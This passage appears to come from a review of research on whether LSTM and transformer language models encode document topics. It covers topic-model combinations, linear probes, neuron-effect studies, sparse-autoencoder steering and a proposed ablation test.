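The improvements almost entirely disappeared. On Associated Press news stories, for example, the four combined models had perplexities 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than the matching LSTMs. The only clear gain was on film reviews, where one of the four lowered perplexity from 66.6 to 64.8. The same model did much worse than its LSTM on the British National Corpus (97.7 compared with 88.8).

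Zheng and colleagues attribute the earlier improvements mainly to unfair comparisons. Many papers had used an LSTM that processed only the current sentence, while the topic model summarised the whole document. On the news stories, letting a plain LSTM use all the previous sentences lowered its perplexity from 65.0 to 56.5. Some papers had also estimated the topics from words the model was supposed to predict.

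To explain why the topic models didn't help, Zheng and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict topic proportions from the LSTM's hidden state. The target proportions came from TDLM, the best of the four combined models, which estimated them for 100 topics from the words so far. The table gives the probe's results for untrained and trained LSTMs, followed by the perplexities of a plain LSTM and TDLM.

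| Collection | Largest topic correct, untrained / trained | Variance explained, untrained / trained | Perplexity, LSTM / TDLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 3.6% / 34.0% | 13% / 62% | 53.5 / 53.7 |
| Film reviews | 2.8% / 18.0% | 2% / 40% | 68.8 / 68.8 |
| British National Corpus | 9.8% / 31.4% | 7% / 38% | 91.2 / 91.4 |
| Wikipedia | 12.8% / 51.0% | 2% / 35% | 89.9 / 90.4 |

The gap between the trained and untrained models is much larger for the LSTM than for GPT-2, probably because the LSTM probe reads a single hidden state, while the GPT-2 probe averages over a whole document. The LSTM has to carry information about earlier words forward to that hidden state, and it does this badly with random weights. The LSTM's scores are therefore better evidence than GPT-2's that training creates topic information.

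The probe explains at most 62% of the variance in the topic proportions. Adding the exact proportions to the LSTM should have supplied the missing information, but it didn't improve its word predictions. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the LSTM already encodes some topic information and doesn't need the exact topic mixture to predict words.

This result bears on whether the LSTM uses topic information, but it has two possible explanations. The LSTM may already use all the topic information that helps, or topic information may help so little that having it or adding more makes little difference. Earlier sentences help the LSTM a lot, but that help could come from names and repeated phrases as much as from topics. Telling the two explanations apart would require removing the topic information that the LSTM already has.

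The experiments used LSTMs, so the results may not hold for GPT-2, BERT and Llama 2. Zheng and colleagues expect transformers to capture topics at least as well as LSTMs, because transformers are more expressive. If transformers also don't need the exact topic mixture to predict text, a model that predicts text better won't necessarily match LDA's mixtures better. That would be consistent with the tiny difference in probe scores between GPT-2 and Llama 2.

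### Changing the topic information

A direct test changes the topic information inside a model and measures the effect on its predictions. No published experiment has done this layer by layer for document topics in GPT-2, BERT or Llama 2, but two studies come close.

Lim and Lauw (2023), in *Disentangling Transformer Language Models as Superposed Topic Models*, looked for topics in the effects of individual neurons in GPT-2. In one version of the method, they activated a single neuron with its neighbours set to zero, ran the remaining layers, and listed the tokens whose scores rose or fell the most. They then searched these lists for groups of ten words that often occur together on Wikipedia. One neuron in the smallest GPT-2 raised the scores of several such groups, including one about markets ("wholesale", "price", "demand") and one about sports.

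A search through hundreds of words will find some coherent groups by chance, so Lim and Lauw ran the same search on random scores. In the smallest GPT-2, the best group among the words each neuron promoted had an average coherence of 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.145 for random scores. The neurons' effects on the output are therefore organised by topic to some extent. This is closer to evidence of use than a probe's score, because it measures a neuron's influence on the predicted words. But we learn little from activating a neuron alone about its role when GPT-2 processes a real document. Lim and Lauw also recorded which neurons were most active on real documents, but didn't switch any of them off. Their main results combine all layers, so we can't tell from them where in GPT-2 the topics are.

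*Model Directions, Not Words* defines topics by directions in a language model's hidden states instead of by words. It finds the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Adding a topic's direction to the hidden states while the model generates text steers the text towards that topic. This shows that the directions can influence the output, but not that the model relies on them when nothing is added, since many directions will change the output if added strongly enough.

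To test this, a researcher could remove the directions that a topic probe reads. With 20 topics, the probe's predictions depend on at most 19 independent directions in the hidden state. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, then

*h*′ = *h* − UUᵀ*h*

is the hidden state without them. The probe would then give the same mixture for every document. The researcher would make this change to every token's hidden state at one layer, run the remaining layers and measure how much worse the model predicts the next word. Removing 19 other directions with the same amount of variation would provide a baseline, since removing any information is likely to do some harm.

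If the model uses the topic information, the damage should be concentrated on words that depend on the topic, such as "hurricane", and should barely affect "States" after "the United". A more specific test is to replace one topic with another. If **w**₁ and **w**₂ are the probe's weights for weather and war, adding

δ(**w**₁ − **w**₂) / ‖**w**₁ − **w**₂‖²

to the hidden states raises the probe's log-odds of weather over war by exactly δ. If the model reads its topics from the same directions, "storm" should become more probable and "battle" less probable.

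A clear effect from removing the topic directions would be good evidence that the model uses them, but the lack of one would be harder to interpret, especially in the early layers. The same topic information may be present in directions that the linear probe doesn't use. Later layers could also rebuild it from the identities of the individual words, since removing 19 of the 768 directions would leave those largely intact. Removing the topic directions again at every later layer, with a new probe for each, would make this recovery harder.
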